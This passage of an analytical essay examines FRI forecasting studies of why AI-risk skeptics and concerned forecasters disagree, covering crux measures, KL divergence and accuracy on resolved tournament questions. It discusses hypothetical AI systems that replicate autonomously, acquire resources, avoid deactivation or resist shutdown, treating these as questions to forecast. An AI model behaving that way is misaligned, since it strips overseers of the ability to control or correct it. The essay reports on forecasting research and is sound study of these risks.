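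If the growth happened, the groups' median estimates of existential catastrophe would still be far apart, at 26% and 0.5%. Ten participants would raise their estimate of the risk in response, eight would lower it, and four would leave it unchanged. Some thought the growth would show that people could control very capable AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was near.

Both groups gave a 5% chance that alignment would get a theoretical solution that experts accept, but they disagreed on how much this would reduce the risk. With such a solution, the concerned group's median for existential catastrophe would fall to 2%, while the skeptics' would stay at 0.1%.

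### Measuring how much a question matters

Participants in the study looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the long-run risk. FRI rated each crux by its value of information to one person, as in *Conditional Trees*, and by its value of discrimination, or how much the answer should reduce the disagreement between two people.

Both measures need a way to express the distance between two probabilities. FRI used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for probabilities p and q is:

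D(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

This is the average loss in logarithmic score for someone who answers q when the true probability is p. Relative to what a forecaster could learn, it gives a change from 0.1% to 0.2% more weight than a measure in percentage points would.

Let U be an existential catastrophe and C a yes to the crux. The following formula reproduces the example that Rosenberg and colleagues give:

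value of information = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

In that example, Alice gives the catastrophe a 20% chance and the crux a 35% chance. Her estimate for the catastrophe would rise to 28% if the crux resolved yes and fall to 15.7% if it resolved no. With base-10 logarithms, the crux has a value of information of 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.217, so the crux gives her about 2% of what she could learn.

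For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' best question was whether the median superforecaster would put AI risk at 5% or more in 2030, which gave the median skeptic 1.15% of the maximum possible information. The concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates, which gave 2.43%. The median skeptic would learn nothing if the researchers did so. Gus explained that the researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so whether he learned anything would depend on their reasons.

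For at least half of each group, some question gave 5% to 10% of the maximum, which is more than these group medians. But a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect a more than 10% chance that near-term news will raise their estimate above 1%, because those cases alone would bring the average of their possible future estimates above 0.1%.

### The best crux

The question that would reduce disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". METR, formerly called ARC Evals, tests AI for dangerous abilities. This question, counting both versions, was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The next best question was the best crux for seven.

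Rosenberg and colleagues work through the example of Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant, whose result was the median among the pairs. Blake put the chance of a yes at 15% and Yael at 31.5%. FRI combined these by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.17%. The table shows their estimates of existential catastrophe. The last column, calculated here from those estimates, sums the KL divergences in both directions, because either person could be right.

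| | Weight | Blake | Yael | Point gap | KL gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| Evaluators find the abilities | 22.17% | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| They don't | 77.83% | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |
| Expected after the answer | | | | 21.7 | 0.466 |

FRI reports that the gap would fall by about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points. But the weighted average of the two possible gaps, 30.3 and 19.2 points, is 21.7, a fall of only 4.6%. The results differ because FRI measures disagreement by KL divergence, which falls from 0.493 to 0.466, or 5.35% before rounding. Taking 5.35% off 22.7 points gives about 21.5, so FRI's 21.48 is the KL reduction expressed in percentage points.

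The expected convergence comes from the more likely case, in which the evaluators find nothing by 2030 and Yael becomes less worried. If the evaluators did find the abilities, Yael's estimate would rise much more than Blake's, and the two would disagree more than before.

The 5% also depends on using the combined forecast of 22.17%. By Yael's own forecast of 31.5%, the expected gap after the answer is still 22.7 points, as it must be, because anyone who expects to lower an estimate on average should lower it now. By Blake's 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points. The 5% therefore mostly measures how far the two disagree about the crux. Whatever the answer, a gap of at least 19 points would remain.

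For another pair, Flint and Riley, the same question would remove 23% of the disagreement, largely because Flint put the chance of a yes at 1% and Riley at 55%. A yes would move some pairs apart. Xander would raise his estimate by ten points because dangerous AI would seem closer, whereas Zoe would become a little less worried because the evaluations would have worked.

As of late 2026, the question has more than four years left. Evaluators can resolve it early as a yes, but they can't resolve it as a no until the end of 2030. AI has advanced faster since the XPT than either of its groups expected, so the skeptics' 1% now looks too low. Still, a yes requires a system that shows all three abilities.

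The question about alignment researchers had the opposite effect, widening the median pair's expected disagreement by 10%. Riley's estimate would fall from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to 33.8% if they didn't, while Claire's would stay at one in a billion either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't become less worried, so the gap would most likely widen.

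### The same criteria, different events

Rosenberg and colleagues caution that forecasters may imagine different events when they read the same crux. If the crux is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried forecaster may picture an AI that holds off powerful governments, while a skeptic may picture a laboratory test that meets the criteria only technically. They could then respond very differently when told only that the answer is yes, even if they would react the same way to the same event.

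For example, suppose two forecasters agree that a dramatic case of resistance to shutdown would put the risk at 20% and a trivial one would put it at 1%. The first thinks a yes has a 90% chance of being a dramatic case, and the second thinks 10%. When asked for the risk after a yes, the first answers 18.1% and the second 2.9%. This sixfold difference comes entirely from their disagreement about which kind of yes is more likely, though it could be mistaken for a dispute about what resistance would mean for humanity. Stricter criteria that excluded the trivial cases would remove the difference.

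James's comments on the evaluators' question suggest that this happened in the study. He noted that the AI might only barely have the three abilities, and that it need not use them in the real world or harm anyone. Wesley, from the concerned group, wrote that his forecast varied "massively" with what counted as resisting shutdown.

A second ambiguity is whether forecasters should consider only the event's own effects or also what it would reveal. A new AI law might reduce the risk by itself, but its passage might also mean that something alarming had happened. FRI thinks most participants considered both, so a forecaster who would worry more if the law passed doesn't necessarily think the law is harmful.

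Participants' answers also changed when they had longer to think. One question asked whether AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37%. When FRI asked again and allowed about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the group's estimate without the deaths. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some participants presumably thought such disasters would provoke an effective response, and others that they would show AI was already out of control.

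These problems make the crux results less reliable, including the finding that no near-term question explains much of the gap. They matter less for the forecasts of economic growth and the main question, where the criteria were more definite and the two groups' estimates differed by factors of about 20 and more than 160, respectively.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed overall by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

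Both groups underestimated AI progress, though the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
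| Gold-level result at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had expected the first olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030, so even the experts were about five years late.

It is hard to say how strongly these results favor the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' probability for all four together would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. But the same rapid improvement in language models probably led to all four, so they are closer to a single surprise. The experts' average probability was 2.5 times the superforecasters', which is probably a fairer guide than 65.

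The climate questions are a further reason for caution, because both groups expected too much progress and this time the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own technology, and the AI experts happened to work on one that did progress quickly.

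The accuracy check weakens one argument for the superforecasters' low estimates, which is that their record makes them better judges of AI. Anyone whose low forecast for 2050 depended on slow AI progress also has a reason to raise it. But faster progress matters less for the 2100 forecasts, because the skeptics of 2023 already expected powerful AI by then and still put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.12%. Their main reasons concerned AI's goals and whether people could control it, so faster progress doesn't contradict them.

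Short-range accuracy was also unrelated to views on existential risk, perhaps because it doesn't measure skill at judging such risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. Both methods do well when the world changes slowly, but neither could predict an unprecedented catastrophe.

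*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a study by Tetlock and others of forecasts up to 25 years ahead, found that accuracy fell faster on topics where experts had no short-run advantage. Experts in the XPT had no such advantage in their overall scores. If the same pattern holds for AI, the two groups' similar scores in 2025 are a reason to trust both less about 2100.

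One question that resolves in 2030 is whether Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, that would be further evidence for the experts' view of the speed of progress, but it would not settle whether such AI kills people.

### Recruitment and worldview

The gap may depend mostly on who took part. Alexander suspected that even some of the AI experts had barely encountered the arguments about extinction, for instance if their job was to "make robot arms". McCluskey admitted he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought the recent advances were hype. So he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed.

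FRI designed the 2023 study partly to answer such criticisms, and the gap between the two groups remained. However, the study's skeptics had already spent months in the XPT and still put extinction below 1%, so people who are easily persuaded would have been less likely to qualify. The study shows that well-informed people can still disagree, but a typical superforecaster might have changed their estimate more than these eleven skeptics did.

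Familiarity with the arguments may matter more among AI researchers. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field found that the least worried were also the least familiar with safety concepts such as instrumental convergence. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may read more about them. The 2023 skeptics knew instrumental convergence well and could explain why others found it alarming, so ignorance of it can't account for their forecasts.

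Recruitment can explain why a group's median is 3% and not 1% or 10%. But neither recruitment nor worldview makes the difference between the groups a matter of definition, because the people FRI recruited still hold different beliefs about AI. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates on the Lex Fridman Podcast, sorts disagreements about AI risk by whether the disputed premise is definitional, factual, causal or moral. By that scheme, the skeptics and the concerned group argued mostly about causal premises, namely what training does to an AI's goals and what people do when an AI misbehaves.

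These arguments rested on different ideas about evidence. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics distrusted theories with many steps and started from humanity's survival over hundreds of thousands of years and the slow spread of most technology. The concerned group doubted that past frequencies were a good guide to something new, and found it stranger to suppose that people would go on living safely alongside something much smarter than themselves.

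An argument about AI can't easily settle a difference like that, which may be why so many hours of discussion changed so little. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the skeptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, and wondered whether personality plays a part. They suggest studying whether the same people would trust or distrust long theoretical arguments on other subjects, and whether those who trust them forecast any better. Until someone does that, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement is specific to AI.
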